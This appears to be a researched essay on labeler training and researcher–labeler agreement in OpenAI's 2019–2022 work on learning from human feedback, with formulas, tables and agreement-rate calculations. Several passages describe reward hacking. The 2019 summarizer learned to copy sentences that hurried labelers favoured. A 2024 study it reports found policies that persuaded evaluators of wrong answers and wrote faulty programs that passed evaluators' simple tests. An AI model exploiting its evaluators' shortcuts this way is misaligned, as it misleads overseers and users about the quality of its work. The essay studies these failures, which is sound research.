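# Labeler training and researcher–labeler agreement in OpenAI's early work on learning from human feedback

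## How human comparisons train a summarizer

Learning from human feedback means training a language model on people's judgments of its outputs. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI used this method to teach a model to summarize. They trained it on 60,000 judgments from labelers, who are paid to judge model outputs. Labelers then compared the model's summaries with human-written ones. For posts from the discussion site Reddit, the labelers preferred the model's summaries 96% of the time.

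The researchers thought the human-written summaries were better than those of the model, which had mostly learned to copy whole sentences. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the post that announced the work, called the human-written summaries accurate and better at capturing the overall message.

The training method leaves room for a large gap between researchers' and labelers' judgments because it pushes the model toward whatever labelers choose. The researchers' own standard affects the model only through the instructions and examples they give the labelers and whatever checking they do along the way.

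### From comparisons to a trained policy

Models usually learn a task through supervised learning, by imitating human-written examples. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), from the follow-up project at OpenAI, gives two reasons to use another method. Imitation does not distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from trivial ones, such as the choice of a synonym. It also trains the model on the bad examples in the dataset along with the good ones. People can often tell which of two summaries is better even when they could not write down a rule for deciding, and human feedback makes use of that ability.

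Training begins with a text, such as a Reddit post. The policy, the language model that writes the summaries, can produce several different summaries of the post because it picks each next word at random, according to a list of probabilities. A labeler reads the post and picks the best summary, a judgment called a comparison. Ziegler and colleagues showed four summaries at a time, rather than two, to get more information from the effort of reading each post. They had first tried asking for ratings from 1 to 10, but two good labelers would often use the scale differently, and scores drifted as labelers got used to the changing policy.

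The next step fits a reward model, a second model that predicts which output labelers will prefer. It starts as a copy of a language model, with the last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. For comparisons between two summaries, Stiennon and colleagues trained it to minimize this loss:

$$\text{loss}(r_\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_0,\,y_1,\,i)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_i) - r_\theta(x,y_{1-i})\big)\Big]$$

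Here $x$ is the post, $y_0$ and $y_1$ are the two summaries, and $i$ is the index (0 or 1) of the summary the labeler chose, so $y_{1-i}$ is the one the labeler rejected. $D$ is the set of comparisons, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The reward $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the score that the reward model, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives to summary $y$ of post $x$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference between two rewards into a probability, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

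Suppose the reward model scores one summary 2 points above another. That gap means a predicted probability of about 88% that a labeler will choose the higher-scoring summary. The loss for the comparison is about 0.13 if the labeler does choose it and about 2.13 if not, in which case training shifts the parameters to narrow or reverse the gap. Only differences between rewards matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it at the average reward of the human-written summaries.

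In the four-way version from 2019, the probability that the labeler picks summary $y_b$ is $e^{r(x,y_b)} / \sum_i e^{r(x,y_i)}$, and the loss is minus the average logarithm of that probability. (The 2019 paper omits the minus sign.) With two options, this reduces to the formula above.

The reward model's loss has no term for accuracy, coverage or style. If labelers reliably pick the summary with copied sentences, scoring such summaries highly lowers the loss, whether or not the labelers had a good reason for their choice.

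Once the reward model is ready, the policy trains against it. The quantity to maximize is the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

$$R(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi^{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

$R(x,y)$ is the penalized reward for summary $y$ of post $x$. $\pi_\phi^{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with its current parameters $\phi$, writes that summary given that post, and $\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model would. RL stands for reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards. SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, which had trained the 2020 starting model to imitate human-written summaries. In the main 2019 runs, the starting model was GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with no special training in summarization. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.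 With the 2020 value of 0.05, a summary that is a thousand times more probable under the policy than under the starting model loses about 0.35 points of reward. The log ratio of the two probabilities, averaged over the policy's own outputs, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another.

The optimizer is proximal policy optimization (PPO). It raises the probability of outputs that received more reward than expected, lowers the probability of the rest, and limits how much each update can change the policy.

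The penalty is needed because a reward model is only trustworthy on the sort of text it has seen. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by training policies under penalties of different strengths and asking labelers to judge the results. A little optimization improved the summaries, but more made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores ran opposite to labelers' preferences. OpenAI's post on the 2020 project, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, includes a heavily optimized summary that begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Penalizing drift discourages this kind of gibberish but does much less to prevent copying, since a sentence copied from the source text is ordinary fluent English. The 2019 policy learned to copy even with the penalty in place.

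Very little of this training involves a person directly. The 2019 policy trained on 2 million summaries, against at most 60,000 human labels, so the reward model scored more than 30 summaries for every judgment a labeler made. If the labels consistently reflect a habit, the reward model applies it across those 2 million summaries.

The loop can then repeat, with labelers comparing summaries from the improved policy. This matters because the first comparisons cover only the first policy's summaries. In 2019 the researchers mostly used online collection, gathering labels continuously while the policy trained and refitting the reward model 19 times. In 2020 they switched to batch collection, in which labelers judge a large set of summaries between training runs.

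The 96% came from labelers who scored the final summaries and who belonged to the same pool, and followed the same instructions, as those who had supplied the training data. A high score from them shows that the policy learned what they reward. Ziegler and colleagues called such an evaluation "perilous" because it cannot show that the labels captured what the researchers cared about.

### The two datasets and the usual yardsticks

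This work uses two collections of text. The first is TL;DR, named after the internet abbreviation for "too long; didn't read". It holds about 3 million Reddit posts, each with a short summary by the poster. Stiennon and colleagues kept only the 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). About two thirds of these were about relationships.

The second is CNN/Daily Mail, a set of news articles with summaries of a few sentences each. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) used a version with 287,226 articles for training and 11,490 for testing. The articles average 781 tokens and the summaries 56.

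The human-written summary that comes with a dataset is called the reference summary. The name is a bit misleading, because a reference summary can be poor. A Reddit user quickly writing a TL;DR was not following anyone's labeling instructions. It is therefore not suspicious in itself for a model to beat the references. The 2019 result was suspicious because of the size of the margin, together with the researchers' own reading of the summaries.

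See and colleagues distinguish extractive summaries, which consist of passages copied from the source (usually whole sentences), from abstractive summaries, which rephrase the source, as human-written abstracts normally do. Extraction is easier, and the copied sentences are about as grammatical and accurate as the original. But only an abstractive summary can paraphrase or generalize, and most researchers in the field saw abstraction as the harder and more interesting goal.

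The simplest extractive summary is lead-3, the first three sentences of the text. It is hard to beat on news articles, which tend to open with the main facts. See and colleagues built a model that could both copy words and generate new ones, but lead-3 scored slightly higher, 40.34 to 39.53, on the field's standard automatic measure.

That measure is ROUGE, which counts how much wording a summary shares with the reference. ROUGE-1 (the source of the two scores just given) counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order. ROUGE costs little and needs no labelers, but it gives little credit to a good summary that uses different words. In 2019, the policy trained purely on human feedback scored lower on ROUGE than a model trained to imitate the references on both datasets, yet labelers strongly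 preferred the policy. ROUGE could not settle whether the labelers or the researchers were right, because they disagreed about the quality of the references, which ROUGE treats as correct.

Stiennon and colleagues also trained on Reddit posts alone because lead-3 does so well on news. Simple extractive baselines did poorly on TL;DR in their human evaluations, so a model had to do more than copy to score well. They kept CNN/Daily Mail to test whether the trained policy could summarize a kind of text on which it had received no human feedback.

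### Agreement rates

Labelers and researchers may want different things, so all three OpenAI projects used the agreement rate to measure how much they differ. The agreement rate is how often two people choose the same output when they see the same options. Researcher–labeler agreement is the rate between a study's authors and its labelers, which can differ from the rate at which labelers agree with one another.

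An agreement rate means little without the rate expected by chance. If one person picks at random among $k$ options, they will match the other person's pick with probability $1/k$, however that person chooses. Chance agreement is therefore 50% with two options and 25% with four. The 2019 project reported agreement on four-way choices and the 2020 project on two-way choices, so their raw percentages are not directly comparable.

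A rough correction is to subtract the chance rate from the agreement rate and divide by the gap between chance and perfect agreement. An agreement rate of 60% then becomes 47% with four options but only 20% with two. The correction is rough because nearly identical summaries are hard to judge in any format, and because the projects counted agreement differently. Stiennon and colleagues excluded comparisons in which the labeler or the researcher had no preference, which probably raises the rate somewhat.

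Researchers can also calculate the agreement rate between a person and an automatic measure. When Stiennon and colleagues compared ROUGE with their labelers, it matched the labelers' choices about 57% of the time on pairs of summaries from models trained by imitation. On the better summaries from the policy trained with human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance.

### The three projects side by side

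The third project, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), trained InstructGPT, a family of models meant to carry out many kinds of written requests. Most of the requests came from users of OpenAI's models, and only about 4% of those asked for a summary. The training loop was nearly the same, except that labelers ranked four to nine outputs from best to worst, and the reward model learned from every pair in the ranking, using the two-way loss.

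| Project | Model sizes (parameters) | Labelers | Labels | Form of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, Ziegler and colleagues | 774 million | Scale AI; number not reported | Up to 60,000 per summarization run | Best of four |
| 2020, Stiennon and colleagues | 1.3 and 6.7 billion | Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge; about 80 | 64,832 | Two summaries, on a 9-point scale of confidence |
| 2022, Ouyang and colleagues | 1.3, 6 and 175 billion | Upwork and Scale AI; about 40 | Rankings for 33,207 training prompts; total number of pairs not reported | Ranking of four to nine outputs |

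Scale AI and Lionbridge are labeling services, and Upwork is a marketplace for freelancers. The figure of about 80 labelers for 2020 comes from OpenAI's post on the project.

The label counts aren't directly comparable, because a label holds a different amount of information in each row. A labeler who picks the best of four summaries prefers it to three others, so 60,000 such labels contain up to 180,000 pairwise preferences. A label from 2020 contains one pairwise preference, plus a rating of how sure the labeler was, which the loss doesn't use. A ranking of four outputs contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the InstructGPT training set had between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before the researchers dropped ties.

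Counted this way, the 2020 project had only about a third as many pairwise preferences as the largest 2019 runs, so more data cannot explain why its labelers agreed more closely with the researchers. The 2020 models were larger, which may account for some of the improvement in the summaries, but model size does not change how a labeler reads a summary.

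## Why the 2019 labelers rewarded copying

For the 2019 summarization task, Ziegler and colleagues gave labelers short written instructions to read the text and select the best summary. They described a good summary as one that was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own. The only specific fault they named for Reddit posts was including information that doesn't appear in the text. For news articles, they added the fault of including quotations that don't appear word for word in the article.

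Copying whole sentences is a safe way to avoid both faults, and the instructions contained no rule against it and no request for brevity. In the body of the paper, the researchers write that they also told labelers to penalize redundancy, but the instructions printed in the appendix don't include this. A labeler who followed the printed instructions literally could choose a copied summary in good faith.

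Besides the instructions, the researchers gave Scale AI, the labeling service, about 100 comparisons that they had labeled themselves. But GPT-2 rarely copied whole sentences before it was trained on human feedback. If the examples came from its summaries, few of them can have compared a copied summary with a good paraphrase, so they would have taught the labelers little about choosing between the two.

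### A filter that could pass a shared shortcut

Scale AI ran the quality control and adapted its usual system to a subjective task and a fast turnaround. It first taught the task to a small group of trusted labelers, who then judged many items made of summaries from the starting model. Items on which several of them agreed became a benchmark. During the main collection, Scale mixed benchmark items with the real ones, kept a running estimate of each freelancer's performance on them, and removed freelancers who did badly. It sometimes also compared labels with a small set from the researchers.

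A filter like this mostly measures agreement with the trusted labelers. Suppose those labelers had picked up a shortcut, such as choosing any summary whose sentences appear in the post, instead of making the judgment requested. A freelancer with the same habit would pass, while one who preferred a good paraphrase would be marked wrong on some of the benchmark items.

Keeping only the items on which trusted labelers agree could make this worse, because labelers using the same shortcut agree more reliably than labelers judging carefully. On Reddit posts, about 4% of the starting model's sentences were copies. If every summary were one sentence long, about 13% of the four-summary items would contain exactly one copy, and three labelers who used the shortcut of picking the copy would all choose it. On the remaining items, they would have to judge for themselves. The researchers agreed with one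 another about 60% of the time on four-way choices. At that rate, three people would all agree on roughly 44% of items, assuming dissenting picks are spread evenly over the other options. The single-copy items, 13% of the original pool, would then make up about a quarter of the benchmark.

All of this is an inference about what the procedure allowed. Ziegler and colleagues do not report how the trusted labelers made their choices.

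"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" also reports that the benchmark items all came from the starting model, so as the policy changed, freelancers could in principle tell them apart from the real items. A freelancer could have been careful on the benchmark items and hasty on the real ones. The benchmark also became less relevant, since it tested people on the kind of summaries that the policy no longer wrote.

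Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) discuss the 2019 and 2020 projects in *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* and recommend practice trials that include merely extractive summaries. Labelers would get feedback after each trial and start work only after rating at least 10 adequately compared with expert ratings. These trials would have tested directly for the copying habit, using reference ratings from someone other than the trusted labelers.

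### Thirty minutes from summary to label

Online collection left little time to catch a bad habit. According to OpenAI, labels typically came back about 30 minutes after the policy wrote the summaries. Ziegler and colleagues fixed in advance how many labels the system needed before the policy could write its $n$-th training summary:

$$l(n) = N_r^0 + (N_r - N_r^0)\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N_\pi}\right)^2\right)$$

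$N_r^0$ is the number of labels collected before the policy starts training, $N_r$ is the total number for the run, and $N_\pi$ is the 2 million summaries the policy writes in training. The system paused if it had too few labels, and it kept at least 1,000 requests waiting with Scale. Under this schedule, three quarters of the labels after the initial set had arrived by halfway through training. With 60,000 labels in total, the system refitted the reward model after roughly every 3,000 new ones.

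Scale evaluated its freelancers during training. By the time it identified a poor labeler, some of that person's labels could already have trained the reward model, and through it the policy. The researchers often discovered a drop in label quality only after a run had ended, sometimes long after.

Copying may also have reinforced itself during training, although no experiment in the paper tests this. As the policy copies more, more of the four summaries shown to a labeler are copies. When all four are copies, a labeler who dislikes copying can only choose the best copied passage. Some items included two summaries from the policy and two from the starting model, but the starting model's summaries were usually false, so they gave labelers little reason to choose a paraphrase.

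Researchers on the project discovered other problems late, too. In a run meant to produce cheerful text, a coding error flipped the sign of both the reward and the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Labelers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the policy learned to write only sexually explicit text, in fluent English. The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only after training had finished. They later suggested a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line, so that labelers could halt a run that was going wrong.

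Collecting all the labels before training did not clearly help. Labelers preferred the online policy to an offline one trained on 60,000 labels of the starting model's summaries, by 64% to 36% on Reddit posts and 65% to 35% on news. The researchers also found that the offline policy's summaries were often inaccurate. Scale gathered the offline labels under the same demand for speed, so this comparison doesn't show whether haste hurt the labels.

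### What the policy learned

The trained policy copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. According to OpenAI's figures, the rates were about 4% and 8% for the starting model, and about 1% and 3% for the human-written reference summaries. The model had no built-in copying mechanism, so the copying came from training on the labels.

The policy was somewhat selective about what it copied. It used the first three words of the text to open 28% of its Reddit summaries and 78% of its news summaries. When the text began with a preamble, such as "hi" or "okay" in a Reddit post, those figures fell to 0.2% and 1.4%. But the starting model also avoided preambles, so the reward model may have taught the policy only to copy.

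In one sample from the paper, a Reddit user writes about a favorite musician after an opening remark about having meant to post on YouTube. The policy skipped the remark and copied the next four sentences almost word for word, a total of 54 words. The user later describes being emotionally destroyed by the music and jealous of the musician's ability, but the summary omits both points. The reference summary was the user's own TL;DR, "Emma music gud yes very love magic". A labeler could reasonably choose the copied sentences over that.

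For the final evaluation, three labelers compared summaries of each of 1,024 texts, and the majority vote decided the result. The researchers separately judged whether summaries of 30 Reddit posts and 30 news articles were accurate, meaning that they contained only statements supported by the text. The trained policy's summaries were accurate for 26 of the posts and 29 of the articles.

| Compared with | Policy's wins, Reddit | Policy's wins, news | Opponent accurate, Reddit | Opponent accurate, news |
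|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model (GPT-2) | 96% | 91% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised model | 97% | 80% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Supervised model, then human feedback | 80% | 74% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Reference summaries | 96% | 84% | not reported | not reported |
| Lead-3 | 45% | 40% | not reported | not reported |

The losses to lead-3 are embarrassing because labelers still slightly preferred the first three sentences of the text after the method had used 60,000 human judgments and 2 million training summaries.

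### Why the style tasks went better

The same project trained GPT-2 to continue excerpts from novels in a given style, for which 5,000 comparisons were enough. Labelers preferred the trained policy to its starting model 88% of the time when the goal was positive, happy text and 86% of the time when it was vivid description. Training on 20,000 comparisons gave no clear improvement, and collecting the labels online made no difference. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* later reproduced the learning curves for these tasks almost exactly, so the training method itself seems to have worked as described.

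The difference most likely arose because a hurried reader can do the style task properly. Each continuation was only about 24 tokens long, and the labeler looked for one quality, with no source text to check against. To judge summaries, the labeler had to read a post or article and four summaries of it, then weigh accuracy against coverage.

The cheerful policy's output was also formulaic. In seven of the nine continuations that the paper prints for it, someone smiles or has a great smile. A smile is a decent sign of a happy scene, so this formula gave the researchers roughly what they had asked for. Copying worked less well as a formula for summaries because it is a good sign of accuracy but a poor sign of the other things a summary should do.

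### Copying as the easiest way to be accurate

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the copying. One is that copying was the easiest way for the model to be accurate. The starting model occasionally copied sentences, and those sentences were accurate. Because labelers had instructions to reject inaccuracy, training reinforced the copying.

The accuracy counts fit this explanation well. The version that began from supervised training copied whole sentences 6% of the time on Reddit posts and 30% on news, and it was accurate on 11 of 30 Reddit posts and 20 of 30 news articles. When it and the supervised model paraphrased, they often swapped names or merged sentences that didn't belong together. On the post about the musician, the supervised model wrote "I'm jealous of Emma Blackery's music and I have no clue why", but the user was jealous of the musician's ability and had no clue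 why the music was so moving.

A rough calculation can show how much of the labelers' preference accuracy might explain. Imagine labelers who care about nothing else. If only one of two summaries is accurate they choose it, and otherwise they toss a coin. If a fraction $p$ of the policy's summaries and a fraction $q$ of its opponent's are accurate, independently of each other, the policy's expected share of wins is

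$$p(1-q) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[pq + (1-p)(1-q)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{p-q}{2}$$

Against the version that began from supervised training, the formula predicts that the policy wins 75% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 65% on news. The labelers actually preferred it in 80% and 74%. For all three model opponents on both datasets, the formula accounts for more than half of the policy's margin above 50%. If lead-3 is counted as always accurate, the formula also predicts the policy's loss to it on Reddit, with a win rate of 43% against the actual 45%. Each accuracy count covers only 30 texts, so these predictions are imprecise, but accuracy could clearly explain much of the labelers' preference.

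A preference for accuracy alone could not have produced the result against the Reddit references, even if every reference had contained a false statement, because the formula gives 96% only if $q$ is slightly below zero. It gives the 84% on news only if about 29% of the references were accurate. The researchers considered the references accurate, although the 2020 team later found more faults in the news references than it had expected. Ziegler and colleagues also concluded, without this calculation, that accuracy did not explain why labelers preferred both the policy and lead-3 to human-written summaries.

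The 2020 data also suggest that people slightly prefer summaries that stay close to the text. Stiennon and colleagues took pairs of Reddit summaries written by the same supervised model and checked how often people chose the one that copied more. Labelers chose it 58% of the time and researchers 62%, a difference within the margin of error. Since even people who were trying to judge carefully had this preference, it is not in itself evidence of carelessness, though a 96% preference over human-written summaries may be.

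The accuracy counts also suggest that the labelers were not the only cause of the failure. Human feedback barely improved the supervised model's accuracy, from 8 to 11 texts on Reddit and from 19 to 20 on news. GPT-2 at this size was bad at paraphrasing accurately, so a careful labeler who ranked accuracy first, as the instructions suggested, would often have had to choose between an accurate copy and an inaccurate paraphrase. Better labels might therefore have produced a policy that still copied a lot, at least until the model improved.

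### Copying as the fastest thing to check

The other explanation is that the labelers took shortcuts. According to OpenAI's post, labelers want to work as quickly as possible, and they can do so by following the rule "if the summary copies, then select it." Verifying a paraphrase takes much longer, since the labeler has to understand the original text and compare each statement with it. The paper says only that the policy "may be exploiting" labelers' reliance on simple rules.

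The shortcut would explain the result against the reference summaries, which the accuracy explanation can't. Reference summaries almost never copy a whole sentence, so a labeler using the shortcut would reject them without considering their quality.

But the evidence for this explanation is indirect. Ziegler and colleagues measured how much each model copied and which summaries won, and inferred from that how labelers worked. They report no interviews with labelers and no data on how long they spent per item. They also did not run the most informative experiment, which would have been to show labelers pairs of equally accurate summaries, one copied and one paraphrased, and see which they chose under more or less time pressure. Hagendorff and Fabi recommend monitoring response times for this reason, and mention pay per summary as a possible source of haste. The 2019 paper does not report how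 Scale paid its freelancers.

Labelers must also have been responding to something other than copying at least some of the time. On news, the references won 16% of comparisons with the policy, even though nearly all of the policy's sentences were copies and nearly all of the references' were not. A preference for copying also can't explain why labelers preferred lead-3 to the policy by 60% to 40% on news, since both copied almost everything.

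The labelers may also have liked the copied summaries. A Reddit user's own sentences are fluent, specific and faithful to the post. A labeler who had never heard that researchers value abstraction would have had no reason to mark a summary down for copying. The final results would look much the same whether labelers were rushing or had a different idea of a good summary. The difference matters for training future labelers, because explaining the task better helps with misunderstanding but does little about haste.

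### Length as a rival explanation

The copied summaries were also long. When the researchers sampled summaries to show to people, they required each one to end between tokens 55 and 75, or at about 40 to 55 words. Summaries in the full TL;DR dataset average 28 words, according to Hugging Face. Labelers had reason to prefer longer summaries, which can cover more of the post, because the instructions rewarded stating the important points and did not ask for brevity.

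The 2019 paper has no analysis that controls for length, so the best evidence comes from the following year. Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts labelers' choices from the ratio of the two summaries' lengths and from which policies wrote them. Controlling for length lowered their policies' win rate against the Reddit references by about 5 percentage points, but their larger policy still won about 65% of the time. The effect was larger on news. Lead-3 summaries, which copy an article's first three sentences, averaged 475 characters and scored an average of 6.23 out of 7, while the references averaged 314 characters and scored 5.54. The researchers estimated that lead-3 would have scored 5.68 at equal length, which means length accounts for about 80% of the difference in scores.

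Length therefore probably contributed to the 2019 results against the reference summaries, especially on news, but it's unlikely to be the main cause on Reddit. In the 2020 data, choosing the longer of two summaries from the same model matched labelers' choices only 54% of the time. But the 2020 summaries were all under 48 tokens, and length could matter more when one summary is twice as long as the other.

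It is less clear how much length contributed to the wins over other models. The researchers' description suggests that they applied the 55-token minimum to every model, which would have made the summaries in those comparisons about equally long. But many of the samples they printed from the supervised model and the starting model are much shorter than 55 tokens.

### The researchers' own diagnosis

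Ziegler and colleagues concluded that label quality had limited their results and that online collection had lowered that quality. They proposed collecting labels in batches instead, so that Scale could take longer over each set and the researchers could look at the labels before using them. OpenAI's post points out that this need not add much work, because human labels are so expensive that there will be few of them, which makes it easy to refit the reward model from scratch each time.

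Ziegler and colleagues also blamed the task. A labeler might have a clear opinion on whether a summary is accurate, grammatical or complete, but choosing the best of four flawed summaries requires weighing those qualities against each other. Honest labelers, including the researchers, disagree about how to do that, which makes careless labelers harder to detect. The researchers doubted that collecting more labels and averaging them would resolve all the practical difficulties.

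"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" suggested replacing the question of which summary is best with a less ambiguous task, such as describing what is wrong with a summary or correcting it. Two people who disagree about a summary's worst problem may still agree that each has found a real problem. Labelers would also find it hard to describe a summary's problems if they had only checked whether its sentences appear in the source.

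Throughout the project, the researchers routinely labeled samples themselves to see how the models were doing, because they knew they would attempt the task honestly. They felt "epistemically uneasy" about publishing the results, and the accuracy counts are the only ones they published. They treated their own labeling as an informal check, although it was the check most likely to expose the difference between their standard and the labelers'.

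The instructions gave labelers no guidance on copying, and neither batch collection nor a clearer question would have changed that. Adding this guidance would have been the easiest fix. When researchers on the 2020 project switched to batch collection, they also kept in much closer contact with their labelers.

### Later evidence on hurried evaluators

The speed explanation is one case of a more general worry, that a policy trained on human approval will learn to exploit whatever its evaluators don't have time to check. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on tasks with known correct answers. They also measured how hard the evaluators worked, which the 2019 project had not done.

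In one task, a model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. In the other, a model wrote programs for difficult coding problems. The researchers hired 35 people from Upwork, who had 3 minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with programming experience, who had 10 minutes to judge each program. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments. For the question task, the researchers trained one policy on a reward model built from earlier evaluators' judgments of similar arguments, and another on a general reward model built from chatbot users' preferences.

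Training the models raised evaluators' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the setup, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. The evaluators also got worse at spotting errors. With the task-specific reward model, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

Laziness doesn't explain the change. On the question task, people used the full three minutes both before and after training. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and tried slightly more test cases.

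The programming task is the closest parallel to the copying shortcut. In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues found that evaluators usually ran a couple of simple tests on a program (2.4 on average) instead of working through its logic. They therefore rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests for the problem. The trained policy then wrote faulty programs that passed all the evaluators' own tests, which it had never seen. Its incorrect programs were also harder to read than before training, so evaluators relied on testing even more.

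Anyone could see that the 2019 summarizer copied, and the researchers noticed when they read its summaries. Wen and colleagues describe a less visible kind of error, and warn that developers who spot-check a few outputs could miss it because it would fool them as well.

In 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll seriously criticized these findings in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that the policy had little chance of answering correctly in the question task. Training cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, and by another language model's estimate, about 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained. The reward models were not given any of the passage, so they could only reward arguments that sounded good.

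Chandna and colleagues then reran the version with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original policy's accuracy had stayed near 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two setups. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, since real evaluators often can't read everything either.

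The critics accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that this experiment shows how strong that incentive is in practice. Their objection is weaker for the programming task, where the cuts affected about a third of the problem descriptions and the reward was designed to imitate evaluators' habits. But they note that a tight limit on program length may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read.

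For the question task, the rerun suggests that the policy learned to persuade mainly because nothing in its training could identify a correct answer. A reward model without access to the passage can't check an answer against it, and neither can a labeler who hasn't read it. The 2019 reward model did have access to the posts, but it was trained on labelers' choices. If those labelers only looked for matching sentences, it could not learn from their choices which summaries were good.

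## Telling random error from shared bias

The copying results show what the policy learned from its labels, but not how the labelers went wrong. If they were careless, most of their mistakes would be random errors, which differ from one labeler to the next and largely cancel out over many labels. If they used the same shortcut, or shared an idea of a good summary that differed from the researchers', their choices would depart from the researchers' in the same direction. Collecting more labels would not correct this shared bias.

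Random error and shared bias have very different effects on a model trained on the labels. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, showed this with simulated data, for which they knew every correct label. They corrupted the labels to imitate human mistakes, trained a neural network on 2,000 of them and tested it on another 1,000. When the mistakes were random, they mostly didn't affect the network's predictions, which matched the correct labels better than the corrupted ones. When the simulated labelers overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too. If the overuse was strong enough, the network scored higher against the corrupted labels than against the correct ones, so testing it on the corrupted labels overstated its accuracy. This could happen even at levels of agreement that researchers in the field considered tolerable.

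A shared bias could have inflated the 2019 policy's 96% win rate in the same way, because its evaluators came from the pool of labelers who had supplied its training data.

### Why one agreement rate is not enough

Low researcher–labeler agreement is compatible with either problem. Suppose researchers who choose the best of four summaries agree with one another 60% of the time, and consider two imaginary groups of labelers. The careless group has the researchers' standard but picks the right summary only half the time, and otherwise picks one of the others at random. The careful group is as consistent as the researchers, but has a different idea of which summary is best on 40% of the items. The error model explained below gives these agreement rates:

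| Labelers | Two labelers | Researcher and labeler | Two researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless, same standard | 33% | 42% | 60% |
| Careful, different standard | 60% | 41% | 60% |

Careless labelers and labelers who share a standard different from the researchers' both agree with researchers at almost the same low rate. But labelers who share a standard often agree with one another, while careless labelers seldom agree even among themselves.

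High agreement among labelers does not show that their labels are correct either. Artstein and Poesio (2008) point out in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that two observers of an event may share a prejudice and both be wrong. Distinguishing random error from shared bias requires all three agreement rates.

### The 2019 rates

Ziegler and colleagues measured all three, but only after they had collected the data. Throughout the project, five different labelers had each answered the same 5% of the items. The researchers sampled 100 of these items, and two researchers labeled each one. They did this for TL;DR and for the happy-continuation task, which they called sentiment.

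| How often they chose the same option out of four | Sentiment | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 25% | 25% |
| Two labelers | 38 ± 2% | 46 ± 2% |
| A researcher and a labeler | 44 ± 5% | 38 ± 5% |
| Two researchers | 62 ± 5% | 61 ± 5% |

The paper does not define the error margins, but 5 points is about one standard error for 100 items.

On sentiment, researcher–labeler agreement falls between agreement among researchers and agreement among labelers, as it does for the careless group above. On TL;DR, labelers agreed with one another more often than with the researchers, even though the researchers were more consistent among themselves.

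### Testing whether random error is enough

The following calculation, which is not in the paper, uses the published rates to test whether random error alone could have produced them.

Suppose every item has one right option. Each person picks it with probability $p$, and otherwise picks one of the other three with equal probability. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014), a paper on combining labels from many workers, calls this the one-coin model. Two people with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ agree if they are both right or if they make the same mistake, so their agreement rate is

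$$a = p_1 p_2 + \frac{(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}{3}$$

For two people from the same group, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are both equal to the group's accuracy $p$. Solving for it gives

$$p = \frac{1+\sqrt{12a-3}}{4}$$

The agreement rate within each group, labelers or researchers, therefore gives that group's accuracy. Putting both accuracies into the first formula predicts how often a researcher and a labeler will agree. This prediction doesn't use the observed researcher–labeler agreement rate, so it can be tested against that rate.

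| Task | Labelers' accuracy | Researchers' accuracy | Predicted researcher–labeler agreement | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.56 | 0.78 | 47% | 44 ± 5% |
| TL;DR | 0.65 | 0.77 | 52% | 38 ± 5% |

If errors were random, a researcher and a labeler on TL;DR would both be right on 49.8% of items and make the same mistake on 2.7%, for a total of just under 52.5%. They agreed on 38%. The gap is about 2.6 standard errors, allowing for uncertainty in all three rates and treating them as independent. On sentiment the gap is 3 points, well within the margin of error, so random error alone fits the sentiment labels but not the TL;DR labels.

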